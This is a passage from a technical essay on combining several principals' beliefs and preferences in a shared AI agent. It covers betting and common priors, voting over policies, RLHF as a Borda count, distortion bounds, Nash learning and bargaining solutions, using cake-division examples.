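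Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this escape works in fewer cases than it seems to. He lets people consider some priors more plausible than others. The group must then ignore somebody unless there is a prior that everyone considers *most* plausible. If Alice's best guess is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, it doesn't help that both regard 0.5 as possible. Even a very small difference between their best guesses is enough for the impossibility. Nakamura notes a matching result in research on trade, where people with similar preferences can reach a Pareto optimal allocation without betting if and only if they share a most plausible prior.

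Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study what a group should do when its members decline to judge. They examine the principle that if no member considers X at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either. They prove that under this principle, the group can count the tastes of several members only if those members all have the same single prior. Otherwise one person's tastes decide everything, even if all the members have the same *set* of priors.

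In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second. In the other state, these values are swapped. Both politicians think the probability of the first state is between 0.2 and 0.8. The first expects 10 from the reform if that probability is 0.8, and the second expects 10 if it is 0.2. So neither can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, and by the principle the group can't say so either. Yet the reform's total value to the two of them is −40 in either state. Their agreement is spurious because it relies on different priors from the same set.

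Kurata and Nakamura then limit the principle to options on which the members' tastes don't conflict. The group's utility is still a weighted sum. Whichever prior is picked from each member's set, the group's set must contain some weighted average of the priors picked. Suppose the reform is now worth 30 to both politicians in the first state and −70 to both in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. One politician puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. A group that kept only the estimate of 0.8 would adopt the reform, although neither politician is confident that it is worthwhile. The theorem excludes this, because the group's set must also include a probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

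These results concern groups that may leave some options unranked. A robot still has to choose an action, so its designer would need a further rule, such as choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome.

### The case for honouring bets

One defence of ex ante Pareto optimality is that rational people may hold different beliefs, which nobody is entitled to overrule. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) points out that objective probabilities may not exist for unique future events, such as a possible war or financial crisis in 2060. In that case, an agent that averages its principals' probabilities replaces their judgements with one that perhaps none of them holds.

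Critch relies more on the practical argument that principals who find a shared machine unattractive will build separate ones. Suppose Alice and Bob would otherwise race each other for the cake. Each is 75 per cent sure of winning all of it, so each expects 22.5 from racing. If a robot averages their beliefs, it offers an even split, worth 20 to each, so both refuse and race. If it instead honours the bet on the colour, each expects 27 and both accept.

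Each owner is confident of winning the race, which is as contradictory as the duellists' confidence, but a robot that refuses to honour bets doesn't change that. One owner still ends up with nothing, and if racing itself has costs, both may be worse off than if they had bet on the colour. This argument is strongest where nobody can impose a solution. Gilboa and colleagues write about what a society should do, and a society can ban duels, but two countries considering a joint AI system may have no authority above them that could ban a race.

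The argument shows only that a shared agent may have to honour some bets to exist. If Alice and Bob each expected 15 from acting alone, both would accept the even split, and the robot's designer could refuse the bet without losing either of them.

### The case for restricting them

The duel supports Pitis's objection about agents that know more than their principals. Suppose the agent has watched both duellists practise and knows that they are evenly matched. It estimates that fighting is worth −2 to each man, but the NRL formula does not use that estimate, so the agent still holds the duel.

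The objection applies only to some of what an agent might know. If the agent sees the practice shots after the launch, it treats them as observations and uses each man's own model to update his expectations. If it knew the men's skill before the launch and they did not, it could tell them, and either man would withdraw once his confidence fell below 5/6 (about 83 per cent). Pitis's objection is therefore strongest when the principals cannot understand the agent's evidence or do not believe it. Overruling them might then spare them a disaster, but principals who foresaw being overruled might not sign.

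Blume and colleagues make a case for restricting bets that doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. They accept people's tastes as beyond dispute but not their beliefs, because people who act on wrong beliefs make choices they would reject if they knew better. They prove that if two traders disagree about the probability of any course of events, no ex ante Pareto optimal allocation in which both consume something can be Pareto optimal under the true probabilities, whatever those are. This is because ex ante optimality requires the traders' shares to vary with the ratio of their beliefs, while optimality under a single true distribution requires the shares not to depend on that ratio.

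In the cake example, if the true probability of red is 0.7, the bet gives Alice 21 and Bob 9 on average. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.1 and otherwise split it. Alice would still get 21 on average, and Bob would get 18. For any true probability strictly between 0 and 1, some policy that ignores the colour improves on the bet in this way.

However, the right policy depends on the true probability of red. The even split is better than the bet for both owners only if that probability is between ⅓ and ⅔. Blume and colleagues find the same difficulty in a market where two traders with logarithmic utility give one of two states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Equal consumption is better for both traders than betting only if the true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Because regulators are no better informed than traders, Blume and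 colleagues look for restrictions that do better over a wide range of possible truths. They say that no measure of welfare they know of, including ex ante Pareto optimality, is fully compelling when beliefs differ.

Restrictions would also limit how much a principal can lose over time. In complete markets, the worse forecaster's consumption can shrink towards zero. Blume and colleagues prove that this never happens to anyone who starts with a share if the allocation is optimal under the true probabilities, discount factors are equal and total supply is bounded.

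### Disagreements that survive common knowledge

Before deciding whether to honour a bet, the principals can ask where their disagreement came from. Suppose Alice and Bob each draw a ball from Mongin's urn, and Alice gets a white one and Bob a black one. Alice thinks the chance that an even number of white balls were drawn is 10 per cent, because Bob probably drew black. Bob thinks it is 90 per cent, because Alice probably drew black too. They disagree as sharply as they did about the cake, and each would be willing to bet. But once they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other drew. Both then know that exactly one white ball was drawn, so they put the chance of an even number at zero.

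Aumann's agreement theorem (1976) covers the general case. It shows that people who share a prior cannot have common knowledge that they disagree about the probability of an event. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice assigns the event probability a and Bob assigns it probability b. Then Alice's private information must lead her to a in every situation compatible with their common knowledge. The probability of the event given only that common knowledge is an average of her probabilities over everything she might have observed, so it is also a. The same reasoning for Bob gives b. Both averages use the same prior and the same set of situations, so a = b.

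Because of the theorem, principals have a reason to talk before they sign an agreement: another person's willingness to bet is evidence. Only disagreement that comes from different priors can remain after they talk, and Critch and Russell assume this kind of "persistent disagreement".

Blume and colleagues deny that rational people must share a prior, since Savage's axioms do not require it. This leaves their case for restricting bets intact, because two different priors cannot both match the true probabilities, but it weakens the case for averaging. If Alice and Bob have exchanged all their evidence and still put the probability of red at 0.9 and 0.1, the average of 0.5 contains no information that either of them lacked. A robot that splits the cake based on that average protects one owner from a loss, but it acts on a probability that neither owner believes.

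## Voting over policies and learning from many people's judgements

Averaging beliefs and adding utilities both require numbers that the principals may be unable to supply. People can often say which of two options they prefer but not by how much, and the numbers they do give have no common scale. A shared agent could instead treat its principals as voters and use their rankings.

### Arrow's theorem

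In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such method has a serious fault. His theorem is about rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It sets three conditions:

- The rule produces a complete and transitive group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the members rank those two. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

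Only a dictatorship meets all three, meaning that the group adopts one member's strict preferences whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum of utilities, because it covers only rules that use rankings alone. Once we fix the scales of the utilities, the sum meets all three conditions without a dictator. But Sen showed that the impossibility returns if the group's ranking must stay the same whenever we rescale one member's utilities. Normalising everyone's utilities removes the arbitrary scales but violates independence, as the example of Bob's carpet showed.

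Voting rules often violate independence too. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, so adding or removing a third option can change which of the other two wins.

### Turning policies into candidates

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, apply voting to a multi-objective MDP. They want to avoid summing people's rewards because a person's behaviour can reveal a reward function that explains it, but not the function's scale. Each principal could in theory rank every deterministic policy, but a machine with 243 states and six actions has about 10¹⁸⁹ of them, far too many to rank in practice.

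Their solution is to describe a policy by the fraction of time it spends on each pair of a state and an action. These fractions form a polytope, and a principal's expected reward is a linear function on it. A policy's rank then becomes a volume:

F_j(v) = (volume of policies worth at most v to principal j) / (volume of all policies)

Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day and nobody cares about its colour. A policy is then described by how often the robot gives the cake to Alice, splits it, or gives it to Bob. These three fractions add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle. With the usual utilities of 0, 20 and 30, F(v) is v²/600 for both owners when v is at most 20, and 1 − (30 − v)²/300 above that. The Borda score of a policy is the sum of the owners' ranks.

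| Policy | Average utilities | Alice's rank | Bob's rank | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always all to Alice | (30, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always split | (20, 20) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Always all to Bob | (0, 30) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin daily for the whole cake | (15, 15) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

No other policy scores above 1.33, so the robot splits the cake. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten doesn't change any of the ranks, whereas with a plain sum it led the robot to give Bob everything.

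An ordinary Borda count over the three unmixed policies would end in a tie, because Alice gives them 2, 1 and 0 points and Bob gives them 0, 1 and 2. The volumes break the tie because they also cover mixtures of these policies, and an owner's ranking of mixtures depends on how much half a cake is worth to them. If half a cake were worth only 12 to each owner, splitting would score 0.8 and lose. The method therefore needs each owner's full utility function, apart from its scale and zero point, rather than just a ranking of outcomes.

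Other voting rules carry over in the same way:

- **Approval.** An owner approves a policy whose rank is at least some threshold α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At α = 0.6 both owners approve the split. At α = 0.9 each would need an average of at least 24.5, which they cannot both have, so the winner satisfies only one of them.
- **Veto.** A fraction x of the principals can block a policy if they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − x of the polytope to it. Alice alone can block any policy she ranks below one half. The policies that nobody can block are the Pareto optimal ones worth at least 17.3 to each owner.
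- **Quantile fairness.** The robot makes the lowest rank as high as possible, which again selects the split. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, for every principal, however many there are.

Approval is easy to compute for thresholds up to 1/e, but it is NP-hard above 7/8, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Alamdari and colleagues used integer programming for the hard cases. They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can watch one of five warehouses at a time, and they scaled each principal's penalties randomly. They measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well relative to their own best and worst policies. With five principals who each cared about one warehouse, the index was 0.44 for the plain sum, 0.29 for maximin and about 0.02 for both Borda and quantile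 fairness. With ten principals who cared about random sets of warehouses, it was 0.20 for the plain sum, 0.21 for maximin, 0.10 for Borda and 0.06 for quantile fairness.

The experiment is good evidence that arbitrary scales make results worse, but weaker evidence for voting, since the plain sum and maximin used the raw scales. It didn't include a sum of utilities normalised to run from 0 to 1, which would also have been immune to rescaling.

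Volumes also depend on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the robot can hand Alice the cake with either arm, and the designer counts these as two actions. Nothing either owner cares about has changed, but policies that favour Alice now fill more of the polytope, so the split's rank falls to 0.44 for her and rises to 0.89 for Bob. Quantile fairness then gives Alice the whole cake on about 27 per cent of days, and the averages are 22.7 for her and 14.7 for Bob.

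### One reward model for raters who disagree

Companies that train language models already combine many people's preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses to a prompt. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a score r, on the assumption that a rater prefers a to b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

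In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to raters' pairwise comparisons of responses to learn a score for each response. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. This procedure treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared opinion.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what happens when the disagreement is real. Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Suppose 80 per cent of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. The chatbot has three possible responses, with the following utilities.

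| | Essay advice | Sports news | Grant advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income users (80%) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Low-income users (20%) | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Average utility | 0.42 | 0.36 | **0.52** |
| Average win rate | **0.90** | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fitted reward | **2.60** | 0.70 | 0 |

Every rater prefers essay advice to sports news, and 80 per cent prefer it to grant advice, so essay advice wins 90 per cent of its comparisons on average. Grant advice has the highest average utility, but the reward model ranks it last.

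The fitted rewards have the same order as the average win rates, which are Borda scores in another form. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this always happens when there is enough data and the model can give each response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual one. For essay advice, the predictions are 0.93 against the grant and 0.87 against sports, which average 0.90. If we count a response compared with itself as a tie, the predicted average is the same increasing function of reward for every response, so a higher win rate requires a higher reward.

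Analysing the same data differently would not help. If low-income users valued grant advice at 0.2 instead of 1, they would make the same choices, but the average for grant advice would fall to 0.36 and essay advice would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot in general identify the option with the highest average utility. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average utility in some cases, such as when people's departures from the average have the same distribution for every option.

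Borda counts also differ from majority rule. If 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and there are no other answers, A wins. Now add C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B, so that the majority ranks them A, B, C and the minority B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C and 40 per cent prefer B to A, so B wins an average of 70 per cent of its comparisons, while A still wins 60 per cent. The reward model now scores B above A, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. This is the failure of independence that Arrow's theorem led us to expect, and it matters for language models because they produce many near-copies of an answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but the designer must first decide how to measure similarity.

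Reward models used in practice can do worse than a Borda count, because they score all responses with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that a linear reward model can rank response Y above response X even when every rater prefers X, which violates Pareto optimality. This can happen when getting that pair wrong lets the model fit other comparisons better.

### How much average utility can be lost

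Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. If raters always choose the response they prefer, this ratio can be arbitrarily large for RLHF. In the college example, high-income users might place almost no value on any of the three responses, while low-income users might value only the grant.

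Gölz and colleagues therefore assume that raters sometimes choose the option they like less, but do so less often when their preference is stronger. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). When β is higher, raters more reliably choose the option they prefer, so their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer it.

Some loss is unavoidable even so. Let β be 5, and suppose 20 per cent of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 80 per cent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority chooses A over another answer 99 per cent of the time and the majority does so 38 per cent of the time, which averages almost exactly 50. With a tiny adjustment to the group sizes, every comparison becomes a fair coin toss. A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but if each person makes only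 one comparison, no method can tell which answer is A. When there are many answers, the guaranteed distortion therefore cannot be better than

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.53 for β = 5 and about β/2 for large β.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It drops the reward model and sets up a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when raters prefer its response. The developer looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. With answers A, B and C above, this policy always gives A, and adding exact copies of B would not change that. Suppose instead that three equal groups of raters rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each answer then loses to another by two to one, so the policy gives each answer a third of the time.

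The proof of optimality is short. Gölz and colleagues show that the probability of preferring x to y satisfies

P(x preferred to y) − ½ ≤ β(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)), where L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the average of the left-hand side is at least 0. Hence L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the highest average utility. The highest average is therefore at most L/ℓ times the Nash policy's average, which is the limit above.

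However, this guarantee covers the worst case and depends on the raters' choices being noisy. In the college example, where they are not noisy, Nash learning also selects essay advice, because at least 80 per cent of raters prefer it to each alternative. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises the method as too pessimistic, because it trains the model against a worst-case opponent that may never arise.

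### RLHF after the results of 2026

Gölz and colleagues found RLHF much worse than Nash learning, but later results have narrowed the gap. Without a limit on how far training may move the language model, RLHF amounts to choosing the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues' upper bound on RLHF's distortion in this case grew with β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved a bound of twice the unavoidable distortion, which grows with β rather than β². At β = 5 this lowers the upper bound from 6.4 to 5.1, although the older bound is tighter when β is below about 3.8.

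In practice, developers limit the movement by penalising differences from a reference model. Gölz and colleagues showed that under this penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In their example, nearly all comparisons pit A or B against C, which the reference model hardly ever produces. A is far better than B on average, but a tiny minority that loves B makes B beat C slightly more often than A does. Because the penalty keeps the trained model away from C, it produces B rather than A on the strength of that slightly better record.

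*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that this failure comes from a mismatch between the distribution of the compared responses and that of the reference model. If the two match and the developer caps extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning. Developers who collect comparisons of their own reference model's responses therefore have less reason to abandon RLHF than the 2025 results suggested.

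### Protecting groups

Average utility can be high while one group does badly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to maximise the expected reward of the worst-off group, which applies the maximin rule to groups. In the college example, with the true utilities, the model would give essay advice 60 per cent of the time and grant advice 40 per cent. Both groups would get 0.46, below the average of 0.52 from always giving grant advice.

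The same policy maximises a weighted sum with a weight of 0.9 on high-income users and 0.1 on the others. *MPO* (2025) explains that, in general, maximin is a weighted sum with the least favourable weights. Maximin also brings back the problem of scale, because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Adding 1 to all of one group's rewards fits the data equally well but can change which group counts as worst off.

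Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a group which is not the worst off may still be far from its own best outcome. Their algorithm varies its responses according to the groups each person belongs to, which may overlap. With enough data, its guarantee for *every* group matches the best possible guarantee for the whole population. Each group's guarantee is measured against the fixed mixture of responses that is best for that group.

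They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, turning the ratings into one simulated comparison per person. Its average distortion for the worst-served of six groups was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing coffees at random, so Nash learning did worse than random choice in this test. On artificial ratings of six answers to one question, the average distortion was 1.07 for their method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice.

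| Method | Distortion at β = 5, with unlimited data | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | At least 2.5 in the worst case | One comparison per person |
| Nash learning | At most 2.5 | One comparison per person |
| RLHF, free to move | At most 5.1 | One comparison per person |
| RLHF near a reference model | Proportional to β if the data match, otherwise possibly exponential in β | For the better bound, matched data and capped rewards |
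| Maximin over groups | No bound for the average | Group labels and a common scale |
| Brodkey and colleagues' method | At most 2.5 in each group | Group labels and separate responses |

The last method doesn't help when one action affects everyone. A chatbot can give each user a separate response, but a robot dividing a cake among several people has to choose one division for all of them. Most of these results are also recent theory, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between voting theory and these methods as not yet settled practice.

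If each rater makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater reveal enough about the mix of preferences to optimise any welfare function.

### Beliefs hidden in preferences

All these methods take preferences as given, but a preference between two pieces of advice usually depends on a prediction. Suppose two raters compare surgery with physiotherapy for a bad knee. Both value physiotherapy at 0.4 and count the pain of surgery as a loss of 0.3. One thinks surgery works 80 per cent of the time and values a cure at 1, while the other thinks it works half the time and values a cure at 1.6. Surgery is therefore worth 0.5 to each, and both prefer it. If a trial then shows that surgery works half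 the time, its value to the first rater falls to 0.2, so that rater should switch to physiotherapy while the second should still prefer surgery. A reward model fitted to their original comparisons cannot distinguish the two raters.

An NRL agent would need this distinction, and so would rules that combine beliefs and values separately. Policy aggregation does not provide it, because Alamdari and colleagues assume one shared transition function and fold any subjective beliefs into the reward functions. If Alice and Bob disagreed about how quickly the floor gets dirty, the same policy would correspond to different points in their polytopes, and they would have no common set of candidates to vote on.

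Voting doesn't prevent spurious unanimity either. Alice and Bob both rank the bet on the cake's colour above the even split, so any rule that respects unanimous rankings does too.

In ordinary RLHF, a rater has to predict how the AI system's advice will turn out, and the system can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this by simulating the outcome before collecting the judgement. This replaces the raters' forecasts with those of a single model, much as Pitis suggested for an agent that knows more than its principals. Raters who distrust the model have no reason to accept this replacement. A designer who wanted to include the raters' own beliefs would have to ask them for predictions as well as preferences.

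## Bargaining over the starting weights

Using a voting rule means counting everyone equally and assuming that nobody can leave. Two owners who could each walk away have to agree on terms instead. Under NRL's theorem, every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum for *some* starting weights, but the theorem doesn't determine which weights the owners should agree on. Critch and Russell leave that choice open and suggest extending bargaining theory to cover choices made over many steps.

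We can use bargaining theory to choose a point on the Pareto frontier, and the weights follow from that point. In the cake example, the frontier we found earlier runs from (30, 0) through (29, 18), (27, 27) and (18, 29) to (0, 30), with Alice's expected utility first.

### The disagreement point

A bargaining problem consists of the set of attainable utilities and the disagreement point (d_A, d_B), the utilities the parties get if they don't agree. If the baker keeps the cake until the owners agree, the disagreement point is (0, 0). If a neighbour has offered Alice something worth 25 to her, it is (25, 0).

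Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one party can cause disagreement alone. Nobody therefore has reason to accept less than their disagreement utility, a condition called individual rationality. Alice has her neighbour's offer, so she can refuse (18, 29) even though it is Pareto optimal.

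The theory doesn't require the parties to share beliefs. It needs a convex attainable set, and the robot's random number already provides one.

### Nash's solution

Nash looked for a rule that picks one point in every such problem. In Kıbrıs's version, the rule has to satisfy four axioms:

- The solution is Pareto optimal.
- If swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities. This is symmetry.
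- Rescaling one party's utilities, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement. This is scale invariance.
- If some options disappear but the solution is still available, it remains the solution. This is contraction independence.

Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the points that are individually rational, it picks the one with the largest product of gains over disagreement:

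(u_A − d_A) · (u_B − d_B)

| Disagreement point | Product at (27, 27) | Product at (29, 18) | Product at (30, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | **729** | 522 | 0 |
| (25, 0) | 54 | **72** | 0 |

No mixture of these policies does better in either row. So the owners agree to the bet on the colour if neither has an alternative to a deal. If Alice has her offer of 25, they agree that she gets all of a red cake and half of a green one.

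We can follow Nash's proof in the second case. We measure each owner's gain in units of what they gain at (29, 18), so that Alice's 4 and Bob's 18 both count as 1. The corner (27, 27) becomes (0.5, 1.5), and (30, 0) becomes (1.25, 0). In these units, the two gains add up to at most 2 at every attainable point. A larger problem, in which every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less is attainable, is symmetric between the owners, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality its solution is (1, 1). Going back to the real options removes some points but keeps (1, 1), so it is still the solution.

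The same calculation gives the weights. The Nash point maximises the weighted sum in which each party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. At (27, 27) with no fallback, the gains are equal and so are the weights. At (29, 18) with the offer of 25, Alice gains 4 and Bob gains 18, so the ratio of her weight to his is 18 to 4, which gives her 9/11. At that weight the robot is indifferent between (29, 18) and (27, 27), so the owners should set Alice's weight slightly higher, and any value up to 18/19 works.

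This also solves a problem with Harsanyi's sum, which depends on the arbitrary scale of each agent's utilities. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten now divides his weight by ten, so the scale no longer affects the result. The disagreement point sets the zero for each agent's utility, which the Nash product needs.

A better fallback doesn't always get an agent a better deal. While Alice's fallback is worth less than 21, the solution stays at (27, 27), because Bob would lose too much if it moved along the frontier. As her fallback rises from 21 to 25, the solution moves to (29, 18), and it stays there until her fallback is worth 28.

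Kıbrıs also reports a very different way to arrive at Nash's solution. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that when two players take turns proposing a division, and each refusal delays agreement, the deal they reach approaches Nash's solution as they become more patient. This result matters to anyone who doubts the axioms but accepts that the owners will haggle.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

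Of Nash's axioms, critics attack contraction independence. Nash argued that if two people would settle on a certain bargain, they should be willing to rule out some of the others beforehand. But the options people give up may affect what they can fairly claim.

Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the robot is at first colour-blind. The Nash solution is then the even split, at (20, 20). Now the robot gets one extra program, which gives Alice all of a red cake and splits a green one. All the earlier options remain, and the most each owner could get is still 30. But the Nash solution moves to (29, 18), so the robot's improvement leaves Bob 2 worse off.

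*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps the first three axioms but replaces the fourth, contraction independence, with individual monotonicity. This requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other party's aspiration stays the same. A party's aspiration is the most it could get from any individually rational agreement.

Again only one rule fits. It gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as high as it can:

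(u_A − d_A) / (a_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B) / (a_B − d_B)

Here a_A and a_B are the aspirations. With the colour-blind robot, this rule also picks the even split. Once the extra program is available, it picks about (21.2, 21.2), so both owners share in the improvement.

This rule has awkward cases too. On the full cake frontier, it picks (27, 27), as Nash's rule does. Suppose the owners then exclude every policy worth more than 27 to Bob. The rule wasn't going to pick any of those policies, but excluding them lowers Bob's aspiration from 30 to 27 and moves the solution to (27.5, 24.75). Under Nash's rule he would lose nothing. Whether he should lose anything depends on whether an option that nobody was going to choose can support a claim, and neither set of axioms settles that.

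With Alice's offer of 25, her aspiration is 30 and Bob's is about 27.4, the most he can get while leaving her 25. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky point, about (28.6, 19.8), each owner gets 72 per cent of their largest possible gain. This point lies on the edge between (27, 27) and (29, 18), so Alice's weight is 9/11 and the owners must also specify the probability that the robot splits a green cake. The robot gives Alice every red cake. It splits a green cake with probability 0.8 and otherwise gives it to Bob.

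Two other rules are common. The utilitarian rule maximises the plain total, and the egalitarian rule gives both parties equal gains over disagreement. Both need a common scale for the utilities. With Alice's fallback at 25, the four rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Alice | Bob | Alice's starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 27 | 27 | 1/2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 28.6 | 19.8 | 9/11 |
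| Nash | 29 | 18 | between 9/11 and 18/19 |
| Egalitarian | 29.7 | 4.7 | 18/19 |

The egalitarian rule is worst for Bob because it counts only what Alice gains beyond the 25 she already had. The utilitarian rule does not depend on the disagreement point, so if Alice's fallback were 28, it would still give her 27, and she would refuse.

Kıbrıs notes that the bargaining rules in his survey depend only on the attainable utilities and the disagreement point, so two negotiations with the same numbers get the same answer however different they are in substance. The rules therefore treat a bet that rests on contradictory beliefs the same as a real gain for both sides. The objections to spurious unanimity apply to a bargained policy as much as to any other.

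### When both sides want a fair deal

If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the cake problem is symmetric and all four rules select (27, 27). Once Alice has her offer, she can use Nash's axioms to defend 29 for herself as fair, and Bob can use Kalai and Smorodinsky's to defend 19.8 for himself. The two solutions differ by 0.4 for Alice and 1.8 for Bob. If neither gives way, Alice gets 25 and Bob gets 0.

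*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this normative disagreement and tests whether it stops learning agents from cooperating. The simplest case is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert and both get 0 if they choose differently.

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
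| **Player 1: Bach** | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, and a shared coin toss between the two gives the highest Nash product. Two agents that both want a fair result can therefore end up at different concerts if they measure fairness differently.

The experiments used four environments. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were bargaining problems: the repeated concert game and a new coin game. In the new coin game, players could collect some coins only together, which favoured one player, and could collect others alone. Always taking the joint coins gave the highest total reward, while a rule that penalised inequality sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a coin alone.

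They trained agents with two methods. In LOLA, each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. In a form of tit-for-tat, each agent follows a cooperative policy for a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner who departs from it. They then paired agents that had been trained separately, as might happen if two companies each built a negotiator.

In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, the separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both had the same welfare function, and much worse if they didn't. In the new coin game, the tit-for-tat agents' scores could range from 0 (failed cooperation) to 1 (the best result by at least one of the two welfare functions). Two separately trained utilitarian agents scored 0.82, but a utilitarian agent and one whose welfare function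 penalized inequality scored 0.12. The agents sometimes punished a partner's attempt at fairness as if it were cheating.

Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. An agent that noticed its partner following a different function drew a new one from its own set before considering punishment. When the utilitarian agent met a partner that accepted both functions, the score was 0.69. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no function in common.

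A flexible agent is at a disadvantage against a stubborn one because it ends up accepting the stubborn one's terms. The concert game shows how far an agent can protect itself. Suppose Player 1 keeps to its part of an equilibrium at Bach, and Player 2 keeps to its part of an equilibrium at Stravinsky. Player 1 can average at most 2, since otherwise it could have gained by deviating from the Stravinsky equilibrium. For the same reason, Player 2 can average at most 1. Any agent that does better than this against a partner with another norm must be exploitable by some agent.

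These were small networks in toy games. Each agent knew the other's rewards, which real negotiators may not, and the two couldn't discuss their disagreement. But the obstacle doesn't depend on those details. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to agree, because choosing the *same* one of several efficient agreements is not a matter of bargaining skill.

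### Later work on bargaining failure

Agents that can read each other's code can limit the losses from failed bargaining without agreeing on what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first principal values three possible slots at 3, 1 and 1, and the second values them at 1, 3 and 1. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

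Each assistant can keep its original demand but add a clause that accepts an improvement if the demands clash and the other program has a clause proposing the same improvement. Here the improvement could be the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, every player prefers a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. One of these is that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. The players don't have to agree on a fairness rule, because accepting an improvement up to that minimum never prevents them from getting a better deal.

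In the concert game, the floor is 2 for Player 1 and 1 for Player 2, which is much better than 0 each. In the cake example, the floor is useless because the frontier runs from (30, 0) to (0, 30), so each owner's lowest efficient payoff is 0.

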